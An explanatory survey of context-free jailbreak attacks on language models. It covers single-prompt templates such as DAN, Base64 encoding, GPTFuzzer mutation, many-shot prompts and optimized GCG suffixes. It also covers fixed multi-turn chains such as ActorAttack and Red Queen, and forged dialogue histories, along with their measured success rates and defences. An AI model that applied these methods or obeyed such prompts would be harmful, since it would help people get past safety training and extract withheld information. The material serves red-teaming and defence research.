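# Template-based and context-free jailbreak attacks, and why they fail when the target model refuses or departs from the script

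## What makes a jailbreak attack context-free

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give an answer its developer meant it to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak attack is context-free when the attacker writes every prompt before the conversation starts and sends them regardless of how the model replies. In a context-aware attack, the attacker, who may be a person or a second language model, writes each new prompt based on the conversation so far. A context-free attacker can't adapt when the model refuses or gives an unexpected answer, both of which happen often.

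### Refusals, filters and judges

The basic method developers use to withhold answers is safety training. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests to decline, or has people rate its answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. A model trained this way refuses forbidden requests, usually with a short statement that it cannot help. Providers also put filters around the model. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the Mastermind attack, describes defences that screen or alter the prompt before it reaches the model, and separate classifiers, such as Llama Guard, that check both prompts and replies.

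An outside attacker can seldom tell whether the model or one of its filters stopped a request. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sees only the text of the replies, not the model weights, the safety classifiers or the provider's hidden instructions. So it makes sense to treat the model and its filters together as the target model, and to count a filter's block as a refusal if it has the same effect.

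A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. The judge is part of the experiment and does not protect the deployed model. Some judges are lists of refusal phrases, and a reply containing none of the phrases counts as a success. Others are classifiers trained to flag harmful text, or general-purpose language models with written instructions on what to count. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of how judges can disagree. A model asked for fake news returns an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The phrase list counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal. A classifier's verdict depends on whether its categories include misinformation, and a human reader may see no harm in the reply.

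Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which the judge records at least one success within the attack's budget of turns, retries, restarts and queries, which the experimenter sets. The ASR can vary a good deal with both the judge and the budget. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges on the same 520 replies, which a single attack had drawn from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from one human annotator's labels. The judge with the highest ASR was a classifier, and nearly all its extra successes were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, that it had flagged as harmful text.

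It also matters which reply the judge scores. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai et al., 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful if any turn within the budget passes the threshold. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) scores only the last reply in its main results. A seven-prompt script that gets its answer on the fourth turn but ends in a refusal would succeed under the first rule and fail under the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many conclusions from ASR comparisons rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, does not treat a large ASR as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts is unclear.

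### The formal distinction

Write x for the forbidden request, qₜ for the prompt at step t, rₜ for the reply to it, and Hₜ₋₁ for the history before step t, meaning every earlier prompt and reply. The target's reply rₜ depends on qₜ and on all of Hₜ₋₁ in either kind of attack, because a chat system feeds the earlier conversation back to the model at each turn. The difference lies in how the attacker arrives at the prompt:

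- context-free: qₜ = f(x, t)
- context-aware: qₜ = f(x, t, Hₜ₋₁)

In a context-free attack, each prompt depends only on the request and the step number, not on the target's replies. Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng and colleagues) distinguishes static from interactive attacks. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from largely the same group, calls context-free attacks "open-loop" and "response-agnostic". It also treats a single prompt as a chain of length one, which is convenient because the same definition then covers a reusable one-shot prompt and a ten-turn script.

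The function f may be random. A language model may write a different script each time, and the attack is still context-free if the script is finished before the first message is sent. The definition also doesn't limit what the attacker learns before the conversation. The attacker model in *SEMA* is trained by running its scripts against a training model and scoring the final reply, so replies heavily shape it during training, but in use it writes scripts without access to any replies.

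Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant whose instructions contain a staff discount code and an order to keep it secret. The forbidden request x is for the code. A context-free attacker writes three messages in advance: a question about the shop's current promotions, a follow-up about the promotion the assistant has just described, and a request for the code. The follow-up makes sense only if the assistant has described a promotion. If the assistant instead replies that it only deals with deliveries, the attacker still sends the follow-up, which now refers to a promotion nobody has mentioned. A context-aware attacker with the same aim would read the reply and ask about deliveries.

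The answer about deliveries is a deviation, meaning a reply that lacks what the next scripted prompt depends on. It is not a refusal, because the assistant did not decline anything the attacker wanted. The formula treats refusals and deviations the same way because both are part of Hₜ₋₁, which a context-free attacker never uses.

### A scale of adaptivity

An attacker can use a little of the history or all of it, so the two formulas are better read as the ends of a scale. With the shop assistant as the target, it runs roughly like this:

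1. Single template. The attacker has one reusable prompt with a slot for any forbidden request, puts the request for the code into the slot, and sends it. No reply can alter the attack, because the attack is over by the time the reply comes.
2. Fixed chain. The attacker sends the three messages above in order, to the end. The assistant's replies change how the assistant reads the later messages but do not change the messages.
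3. Fixed chain with retries. If the assistant refuses a message, the attacker sends that step again, unchanged or reworded, before going on. At a minimum, one fact about the reply (refused or not) now affects what happens next.
4. Chain whose later steps the attacker rewrites. There is a plan at the outset, but the answer about deliveries leads the attacker to replace the remaining messages. This is replanning, and it goes further than rewording the one that failed.
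5. Attack composed turn by turn. The attacker starts with the aim and perhaps a general style of approach, and writes each message from the conversation so far. Crescendo, in which a language model plays the attacker and moves by degrees from harmless questions to the forbidden one, is the usual example.

A fixed chain with retries is a borderline case. If t counts steps and the attacker resends a refused step word for word, qₜ = f(x, t) still holds, although the number of messages now depends on the replies. If the attacker rewords the step to get around the reason given for the refusal, the formula no longer holds. Papers often use "retry" for both.

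Rollback does not fit the scale neatly either. The attacker returns to a point in the conversation before the refused exchange, which removes that exchange from the history, and tries again. The next message may be the old one or a new one, so rollback can be used with either fixed or improvised text. Zhang and colleagues handle this by recording separately whether the attacker plans the prompts offline or generates them online, how the attacker repairs a failed prompt, and what rule decides between advancing, retrying, restarting from an earlier turn and stopping. The survey by Li and colleagues sorts attacks that manage a strategy into three grades. In a fixed-strategy attack, people design the whole strategy in advance. In adaptive optimization, a success signal guides the choice among candidate strategies. In an agent-based attack, a language model reads the replies and revises its approach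 in words. The five-step scale is cruder than either scheme, but it shows how much the target's behaviour influences the attack.

### Why the labels are in dispute

Published attacks do not always fit their labels. The clearest examples are ActorAttack and Chain of Attack. ActorAttack, which Ren and colleagues later renamed ActorBreaker, builds its questions around people and things connected with the forbidden topic. Chain of Attack steers the conversation towards the topic in stages.

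| Source | ActorAttack / ActorBreaker | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Mastermind paper | context-free | context-aware |
| Feng and colleagues, *SEMA-Auto* | static | interactive |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MT-JailBench* | prompts written in advance, response-driven repair | prompts written in advance, response-driven repair |
| Li and colleagues, *SoK* | adaptive optimization | agent-based |

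The Mastermind paper and *SEMA-Auto* put the two attacks in opposite categories. *MT-JailBench* gives both attacks the same entry on each of the two criteria, and the survey classifies both as adaptive, but to different degrees.

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker model writes all of its questions before it contacts the target. In an optional step, the attacker then drops or rewrites questions according to the target's replies. The attack is a fixed chain only when this step is switched off. The attack in *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also begins with a chain written in advance, but an updating stage can regenerate the current prompt or go back a turn, depending on how close the target's reply has come to the forbidden request. The paper reports results with and without this feedback under separate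 names.

Both attacks start from a script and can revise it. The Mastermind paper labels ActorAttack by its script and Chain of Attack by its revisions. The distinction has some merit, since Yang and colleagues present feedback as central to Chain of Attack, while Ren and colleagues offer it as an extra in ActorAttack. Li and colleagues also hedge, writing that ActorAttack "mostly relies on pre-defining the sub-queries". But taken at face value, the labels wrongly imply that ActorAttack has no way to recover.

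ASJA uses a genetic algorithm to improve invented dialogue histories. The Mastermind paper lists it as context-free and the survey lists it as adaptive optimization, probably because the search for a good history can be seen as either preparation or part of the attack. The survey's two reviewers ran into the same question. They agreed on 40 of 45 attacks and had to discuss the other five. They disagreed mainly about whether a change of strategy happened online or was only offline preprocessing, and about what counts as coordinated branching.

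One can classify a particular run of an attack with some confidence if its retry rule is stated and it is clear which optional parts were on. An attack success rate (ASR) reported only for "ActorAttack" could be evidence about either fixed chains or repaired ones.

### The claim that fixed chains break

Li and colleagues write that when the target refuses an intermediate question or departs from the expected flow, "the pre-defined attack chain typically fractures", because context-free methods can neither replan nor recover. This claim comes from their review of earlier work, not from an experiment, and is part of a list of limitations that leads up to their own adaptive attack. The passage doesn't report how often fixed chains meet a refusal, or how many of those chains then fail.

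The reasoning is plausible but limited. In the shop example, a follow-up about a promotion that nobody mentioned is unlikely to help. But the attacker's third message still asks for the code, whether or not the follow-up made sense. How badly the chain breaks depends on how much the last message relies on the earlier ones, which varies from chain to chain. "Typically" is a claim about frequency, whereas Li and colleagues claim more modestly in their survey that a route fixed in advance limits recovery once the target resists.

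*SEMA* makes nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that tying each prompt to the target's last reply makes the search brittle and resource-intensive. Feng and colleagues are worried about what they call intent drift. The target deflects politely at an early turn, the attacker follows the deflection, and a conversation meant to find out how to break into a computer ends as a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The attack fails even though the target never refuses. A script written in advance cannot drift in this way. Eight months later, in *SEMA-Auto*, six of the paper's seven authors named the inability to react to replies as the weakness of static attacks. The Mastermind paper accepts the point about drift, and its list of limitations includes both turn-by-turn attacks losing sight of their goal and the rigidity of chains.

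## How a single-prompt template is built

A single-prompt template is one of the simplest jailbreak attacks. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *GPTFUZZER* as a scenario plus a slot for a question. They left out prompts that suit only one question, since someone would have to edit those by hand for every new request.

### The parts of a template

The text around the slot is the same in every use, so it can't depend on what the request is about.

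The framing disguises the request. A question that the model would refuse if asked directly may instead appear as a line in a story, or as something a character has to answer. The attacker can also disguise the text itself, for example by encoding the request so that it no longer looks like a question.

Most templates also constrain the form of the reply. The attacker tells the model how to begin, what to leave out or which format to use. These instructions are meant to block refusals, whatever the subject of the request. Early models refused in much the same way each time, with an apology, a statement that they could not help and perhaps some advice. If the instructions forbid all of that, the model can only refuse by disobeying them.

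For the shop assistant with the secret discount code, a template might present the conversation as a staff training exercise, ask for the answer formatted as a till receipt with no remarks, and leave a blank for the information wanted. The attacker could fill the blank with "discount code" one day and "manager's birthday" the next. The training exercise makes disclosure look like part of the job, and the receipt format leaves no obvious place for a refusal.

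Framing and form often overlap. If the attacker gives the model a character to play, the description usually covers how the character talks, and saying that the character never apologizes also constrains the form of the reply.

### Why templates worked on early models

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

One weakness that these templates exploit is called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, a template may tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic yes. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself, and training has taught the model not to refuse harmless instructions. It then goes on to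 answer the request, because a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic yes in the text it learned from. Forbidding the usual words of refusal has a similar effect, because it makes the typical first words of a refusal less likely, and a reply that starts as an answer tends to continue as one.

Wei and colleagues think a bigger model would not solve this, because the conflict is in the training objective. They say GPT-4 is based on OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method rewards answers that people prefer but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Even safety training therefore trades safety off against other goals.

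The idea was tested on 32 forbidden requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of them when asked directly, seven when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, and two when the phrase was only a greeting. It answered eight when given rules against refusing, and none when those rules were reversed. So the specific instructions matter, though the numbers are small. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none with the agreeable phrase and five with the rules against refusing.

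The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model's safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than the text from which it learned its general abilities, so an attacker can look for input that the model understands but has never learned to refuse. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests when they were encoded this way. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, and about nine in ten of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. The attack only works on a model that can decode the request, which is why Wei and colleagues expect new abilities to bring new weaknesses.

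Combinations did much better than single devices. The best one got GPT-4 to answer 30 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 26. It also worked on 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing their attacks, getting answers to 93% from GPT-4 and 87% from Claude v1.3. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking its accuracy.

This evidence is consistent with the two causes but does not prove them. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures remain insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalization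 and hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually may succeed when combined.

### Where the templates came from

Ordinary users wrote most of the early templates and shared them online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreak prompts, mostly identified by their posters' tags. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Longer ones were not reliably more effective.

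Shen and colleagues identified 803 accounts that had posted at least one jailbreak prompt. Nearly four in five had posted only once, but 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days. They grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 families. Most families were small and lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones circulated for 208 days. The oldest family grew out of DAN, a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules. In a smaller study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreak prompts.

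Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on 390 questions, asking each question five times per prompt. The questions covered 13 areas restricted by OpenAI's usage policy. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the 55 templates got an answer 68.5% of the time on average, and the best got one 99.8% of the time. The templates don't account for all of that average, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a template, including nearly all those about political lobbying. Their effect is clearer for illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. These are shares of replies rather than of requests, so they are not directly comparable with an ASR.

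The researchers then repeated the test on two later versions of the same model.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No template | Average of 55 templates | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The templates stopped working on the November version, although it answered the bare questions as readily as the earlier versions and so had not become stricter about the subjects. When Shen and colleagues put a sum such as one plus one into a failed template, the model refused that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against the templates. However, three templates from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time.

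By then the DAN family had stopped spreading, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attributed to patches of this kind. The models in these tests are now several generations old, so the 2023 success rates are not a guide to how well the same prompts work today.

### Automatic variation

GPTFuzzer, built by Yu and colleagues, automates the rewriting that users had been doing by hand. It is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. The researchers started with 77 human-written templates and 100 forbidden questions. The program picks a template and has ChatGPT rephrase, shorten or extend it, write a new one in the same style, or merge it with another. It then puts a question in the slot, sends the result to the target and uses a classifier to judge the reply. The program adds successful templates to the pool for further alteration and drops the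 others.

The human-written templates did very well on ChatGPT, where the best one worked on 99 of the 100 questions. They did badly on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training. The best template worked on only 20 questions, and 47 of the 77 worked on none. After 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer produced a template that worked on 60. A separate run that started with only the 47 failed templates still found one that worked on 53, so a template that fails may be only a few edits away from one that succeeds.

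The edits need feedback, though. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without using the target's replies, and the rewrites did about as well as human-written templates. So GPTFuzzer, like the trained attacker in *SEMA*, needs replies while searching, but the finished template is context-free.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. New templates tend to resemble the ones they were derived from, so the method is unlikely to find a new kind of attack. The search also takes so many queries that a provider might notice and block it.

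### Many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt replaces the story or character with a long list of examples. The attacker fills one message with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should decline, then puts the real request at the end. In the shop example, dozens of made-up customers would ask for confidential details and get them, and then the attacker would ask for the discount code.

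Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five such exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. They explain this by in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The effect follows a regular curve. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

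The left side gets smaller as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C and K are constants, and α sets how fast additional examples help. The same type of curve described how models learned harmless tasks from examples, which supports the explanation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made the attack less likely to work with few examples but did not reduce α, so an attacker could make up the difference with a longer prompt. Larger models also learned faster from the examples. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says that training a model specifically to refuse such prompts only delayed the attack, whereas screening and altering the prompt beforehand worked much better.

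The examples need not match the request's subject, but they do need to be varied. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content, examples only about discrimination did not work. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. An attacker could in principle reuse one long, varied set of exchanges for many requests, like an ordinary template.

A many-shot prompt is a fake conversation in which the attacker has written both sides. The invented assistant always cooperates, so the real model has no chance to refuse or change the subject before the final request. In an attack that uses a series of real messages, the model could do either partway through. The standard version of the many-shot prompt requires API access, because consumer chat apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented history.

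### Optimized suffixes

An optimized suffix is a fixed string that the attacker adds after the request. A program finds the string by trial and calculation, and it usually makes no sense to a human reader. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

The aim is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, which is the same weakness that Wei and colleagues exploited with plain instructions. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y for an agreeable opening that repeats the request. The program looks for the s that minimizes

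L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where p is the probability the model gives to that opening. The search needs a model whose internals are open. At each step the program uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect L, to list promising replacements for each token of the suffix. It tries a random sample of these replacements, keeps the one with the lowest L, and repeats the process several hundred times. To get a suffix that works for many requests, it adds up the losses for 25 different requests, and it can do the same across several models.

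On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix made this way worked on 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search. Suffixes developed on small open models also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search. The best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, but only 1.8% with Claude 2. Asking GPT-4 to start with an agreeable phrase, without a suffix, worked on 13.1%. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, the figures rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

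Transfer was limited even among the models where it worked. Running the search for too long could make a suffix less effective on other models, because the suffix became too closely fitted to the ones used in the search. Joining three suffixes together raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the message and responded with a clarifying question. Such replies departed from the script without refusing, and an attacker who was reading them could have answered the question.

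### What a template gains and gives up

The main advantage of a template is that the work is done only once. Writing one or running a search for one may take skill, patience and thousands of queries, but using the result only requires pasting in a request. Templates also became easy to find. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection.

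A single-prompt template gives the attacker only one attempt, but someone with several templates can try them all. Using the five best human-written templates instead of one raised the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 47% of questions. Wei and colleagues report a 100% success rate for what they call an adaptive attack, which counts as successful on a request if any of 28 methods worked. No prompt in that test took account of an earlier reply, so it is better described as a context-free attack with more attempts.

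A user also learns little from a failed template, because a refusal does not show whether the request or the framing triggered it. Shen and colleagues could narrow this down by putting a harmless arithmetic question in the slot, but that takes extra queries and a user who wants to find the cause. Sometimes the template itself causes the failure. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the political-lobbying questions when asked directly but 89.6% with a template, partly because some templates gave it a character who had no interest in writing campaign emails. Anyone reading the reply would see what had gone wrong, but the template stays the same for the next user.

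A template's fixed wording also makes it easy to recognize. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless question inside the role-play templates that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that had gotten GPT-4 to comply with 24 of the 32 forbidden requests. Optimized suffixes stand out because few people write strings like that. Yu and colleagues note that a simple keyword check could still catch a GPTFuzzer prompt, because GPTFuzzer leaves the request unaltered.

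Blocking known wording is easier than blocking the idea behind it. Most jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a filter for role-play would block many harmless users. Attackers can easily evade a filter for exact wording by changing some of the words. When Shen and colleagues altered a tenth of the words in the most effective templates, the best success rate on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 went from 47.7% back up to 85.7%.

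## How a fixed multi-turn chain is built

To build a fixed chain, the attacker divides a request that the target would refuse into several messages that each look acceptable, whereas with a single-prompt template the attacker has to disguise the request and make it in the same message. The attacker uses the early messages to collect background or set a scene, then uses the last to ask for something that amounts to the forbidden answer when read together with the earlier turns.

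### Why the steps get through

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Context Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models From First Principles*, describe the idea with a simple model. Suppose each message has a level of harmfulness V, and the target refuses anything above a threshold τ. Write x for the forbidden request, qₙ for the last prompt and H for the conversation before it. The attacker wants

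V(qₙ) < τ < V(x), while V(H + qₙ) ≈ V(x)

The last prompt is mild enough to pass by itself, but in context it asks for nearly the same thing as x.

This only works if the target gives too little weight to H, since it receives both H and qₙ and could in principle evaluate them together. Sun and colleagues think models do this badly because safety training contains few long conversations with complicated contexts. In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that the training examples are mostly single exchanges and that the longer conversations used in safety work tend to stay on one topic. Neither paper tests its explanation directly. Sun and colleagues call their inequalities intuitions and do not measure V or τ.

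The steps also have to fit together. For the shop assistant with the secret discount code, the chain of three messages looks like this, with the replies it relies on in brackets:

> question about current promotions → (assistant names a promotion) → question about how staff apply it at the till → (assistant mentions a code) → request for the code

The attacker controls only the text outside the brackets. Without the bracketed replies, the third message still makes sense, but it looks like a stranger asking for a staff code.

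A different chain for the same secret would be:

> request for the first half of the code → (first half) → request for the second half → (second half) → request to join the two halves

Here the last message does not mention a secret, so the request is better hidden, but the message is useless if the assistant has withheld either half. Relying on earlier replies helps to hide the request and also makes the chain fragile.

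In their survey, Li and colleagues tested attacks that run in a single conversation. They found evidence that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the steps than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

### Writing a step before seeing the last reply

The main difficulty in writing a fixed chain is that the attacker has to write the second message before seeing the model's reply to the first. Four attacks published in 2024 deal with this in different ways.

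Zhou and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by splitting each forbidden request into loosely related questions that make sense separately. The chains they wrote by hand had 2.43 questions on average and never more than four, and GPT-4 wrote a second set that averaged two. The last prompt, which depends most on the replies, has the target combine or reverse what it has already said.

The Context Fusion Attack, by Sun and colleagues, puts more of the context in the attacker's messages. A program picks out the words in the request that are likely to cause a refusal, and a language model writes questions that build a scene around them. The program then rewrites the request so that it refers to the scene instead of using those words. Sun and colleagues call this "dynamic" because the request enters the conversation late, much as some malicious software loads its harmful part only when it runs.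 They do not describe adjusting the attack to the target's replies.

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote the whole conversation as a template. They had a language model produce 40 scenarios of different lengths, in which the user seems to have a protective reason for asking. Each scenario has a slot for a harmful action, and filling it with each of 1,400 actions gave 56,000 attacks. As with a single-prompt template, the fixed text does not suit every request. The scenarios are about someone planning to do something, so they worked poorly for requests about saying something offensive.

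ActorAttack fills the gaps with guesses. The attacker model writes a question, predicts the target's reply, and writes the next question as if the prediction were real. Ren and colleagues call this self-talk. If r̂ is a predicted reply, each question has the form

qₜ = f(x, q₁, r̂₁, …, qₜ₋₁, r̂ₜ₋₁)

The finished chain is still context-free because this formula uses no real replies, though it resembles the formula for a context-aware attack. Ren and colleagues assume that language models trained on similar data will answer the same question in similar ways. If they do, a chain written by talking to one model should also fit another.

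They also write three chains for each request, in case some of their guesses are wrong. Each chain has a different starting point and up to five questions. In one test they varied how many kinds of starting point they used, such as people or things that spread the harmful idea or that regulate it. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 44% with one kind to 80% with all six, although each added kind helped less than the one before. An attacker can therefore use spare chains to make up for some that fail, without reading any replies.

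### Results and room for repair

All four papers used public collections of forbidden requests. Providers have since replaced most of the models, so the results are now of historical interest.

| Attack | Requests | Targets | Main result (ASR) | Repair after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AdvBench (520) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, Gemini Pro | 23% (Claude 2) to 81% (Gemini Pro) with handwritten chains | none described |
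| Context Fusion Attack | AdvBench (520), MaliciousInstruct (100), JailbreakBench (100) | Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 1.5 7B, ChatGLM4 9B, Qwen2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 on the web | 20% (Llama 3) to 68% (GPT-3.5); 90% on a hand-tested subset for GPT-4 | none described |
| Red Queen | 1,400 actions drawn from BeaverTails | ten models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mixtral families | 20% (Llama 3 8B) to 82% (GPT-4o), averaged over chain lengths | none described |
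| ActorAttack | HarmBench | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 77.7% on average | optional |

The rates can't be compared between rows because each paper used its own judge. When Zhou and colleagues tested handwritten chains against GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge classified 39% of the conversations as harmful, Llama Guard classified 8.5%, and OpenAI's moderation tool classified none. They also judged whole conversations instead of single replies. For the Context Fusion Attack, the table gives the lower of two sets of figures, the one from a pair of harmfulness classifiers. On ChatGLM4, the classifiers gave a rate of 53%, while a pair of language-model judges gave 81%.

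In the first three papers, a refusal has no effect on the messages that follow. None of them mentions resending a message, rewording it or going back a turn. This is clearest for Red Queen, because Jiang and colleagues gave the target the complete scenario at once and scored only its reply to the last message. The assistant's earlier lines therefore seem to have been scripted too. If so, the 82% on GPT-4o measures how often the last message works when all the earlier turns have followed the script, and is weak evidence of how often a live conversation would get that far.

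In ActorAttack's optional repair step, a judge model checks each reply. If the target replies that it does not know how to answer, the attacker drops the chain and starts another. This usually happens at the first question, so few queries are wasted. If the target refuses, the attacker rewords the question in less explicit terms and can use the target's earlier replies to do so.

The rates behind the average in the table match those Ren and colleagues report with repair switched on, so the average is not a result for a fixed chain. With repair off, they report an average of 72.7% over five of the six models. Later papers can contain the same ambiguity. *GRAF* (2025), for example, compares against this attack and describes it as refining its questions when the target rejects them.

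Some attacks failed even though the target did not refuse. When Red Queen failed, the target often wrote a harmless plan that fit the story, such as preparations for a literature presentation. Vicuna sometimes responded to the Context Fusion Attack with repetitive or garbled text, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the model's general weakness with long contexts. An attacker reading these replies might have tried something else, but the scripts did not allow for that.

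A fixed story is also easy to train against. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 11,200 examples of their attack paired with safe answers, and the attack's success rate fell from 37.9% to 1.3%. But the training examples covered all 40 scenarios, so the result does not show that the model would recognize a new story.

### Folding the conversation into one prompt

An attacker can put all the steps into one message so the target can't reply between them. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using the Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset, which contains 537 successful conversations written by professional testers. They discarded the replies and arranged the testers' messages as a list in one of three fixed formats. The target then works through the list in a single reply.

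In the original conversation, the last reply Aₙ depends on all the earlier prompts P and replies A:

Aₙ = LLM(P₁, A₁, P₂, A₂, …, Pₙ)

After the conversion there is only one reply:

A = LLM(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

The steps can still depend on each other. If the second item refers to the answer to the first, the target has to answer the first before the second. But the target can no longer steer the conversation elsewhere between steps, because all the items arrive in one message. It can refuse the whole list or skip an item, and the attacker will not respond to either.

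Ha and colleagues compared the converted prompts with the original conversations on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. A GPT-4o judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. The converted prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model. The largest gain over the original conversations was 17.5 percentage points, on GPT-4o. Ha and colleagues also report that the converted prompts were more likely to get past Llama Guard.

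There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- For each conversation, Ha and colleagues took the highest score from the three formats and compared it with one run of the original. Three attempts would probably beat one even if the formats were no better.
- They scored only the last reply of the original conversation. The single reply to a converted prompt contains the answers to all the steps, so harmful material from an early step counts in one case and not in the other.
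- The testers had adapted their messages to the model they were attacking at the time. When Ha and colleagues reran the conversations on their own four models, nobody was there to adapt them. The originals had become fixed chains.

The comparison is between two kinds of context-free attack, so it can't show that a single prompt does as well as a person who reads the replies.

Two of the earlier studies also tried merging their steps into one prompt. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the share of harmful results fell from 38–39% to 9.6% on GPT-4, and from more than 80% to 22% on Gemini Pro. Jiang and colleagues' results varied by model. Separate turns did better than a merged version on eight of their ten models, including GPT-4o, where the success rate was 82% with separate turns and 65% with the merged version. But on Llama 3 8B, the merged version did better, with 37% compared with 20%.

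The formats may explain part of the disagreement. Ha and colleagues designed theirs to make the target answer every item in order, while Zhou and colleagues combined the questions to see whether the turns mattered. The source of the chains may matter too, since every conversation in the human dataset had already worked on some model. Jiang and colleagues also tested the turns and the story separately. Asking GPT-4o for a harmful plan over three turns, with no cover story and a stock greeting as the assistant's earlier replies, worked 0.9% of the time. The story alone, in one message, worked 65% of the time. The turns helped their attack on most models, but on GPT-4o most of the effect came from the story.

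### Inventing the history

Another way to keep the target from disrupting the chain is to write its earlier replies for it. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on how chat systems store conversations. The system joins past messages into one text and marks who wrote each part. This text is the model's only record of its earlier replies, so if someone changes one, the model works from the changed version.

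In the shop example, the attacker would send a history in which the assistant has already named a promotion and mentioned a staff code, followed by a real request for the code. Every bracket in the first diagram now contains text the attacker wrote. The target writes only the last reply, and it can still refuse the request.

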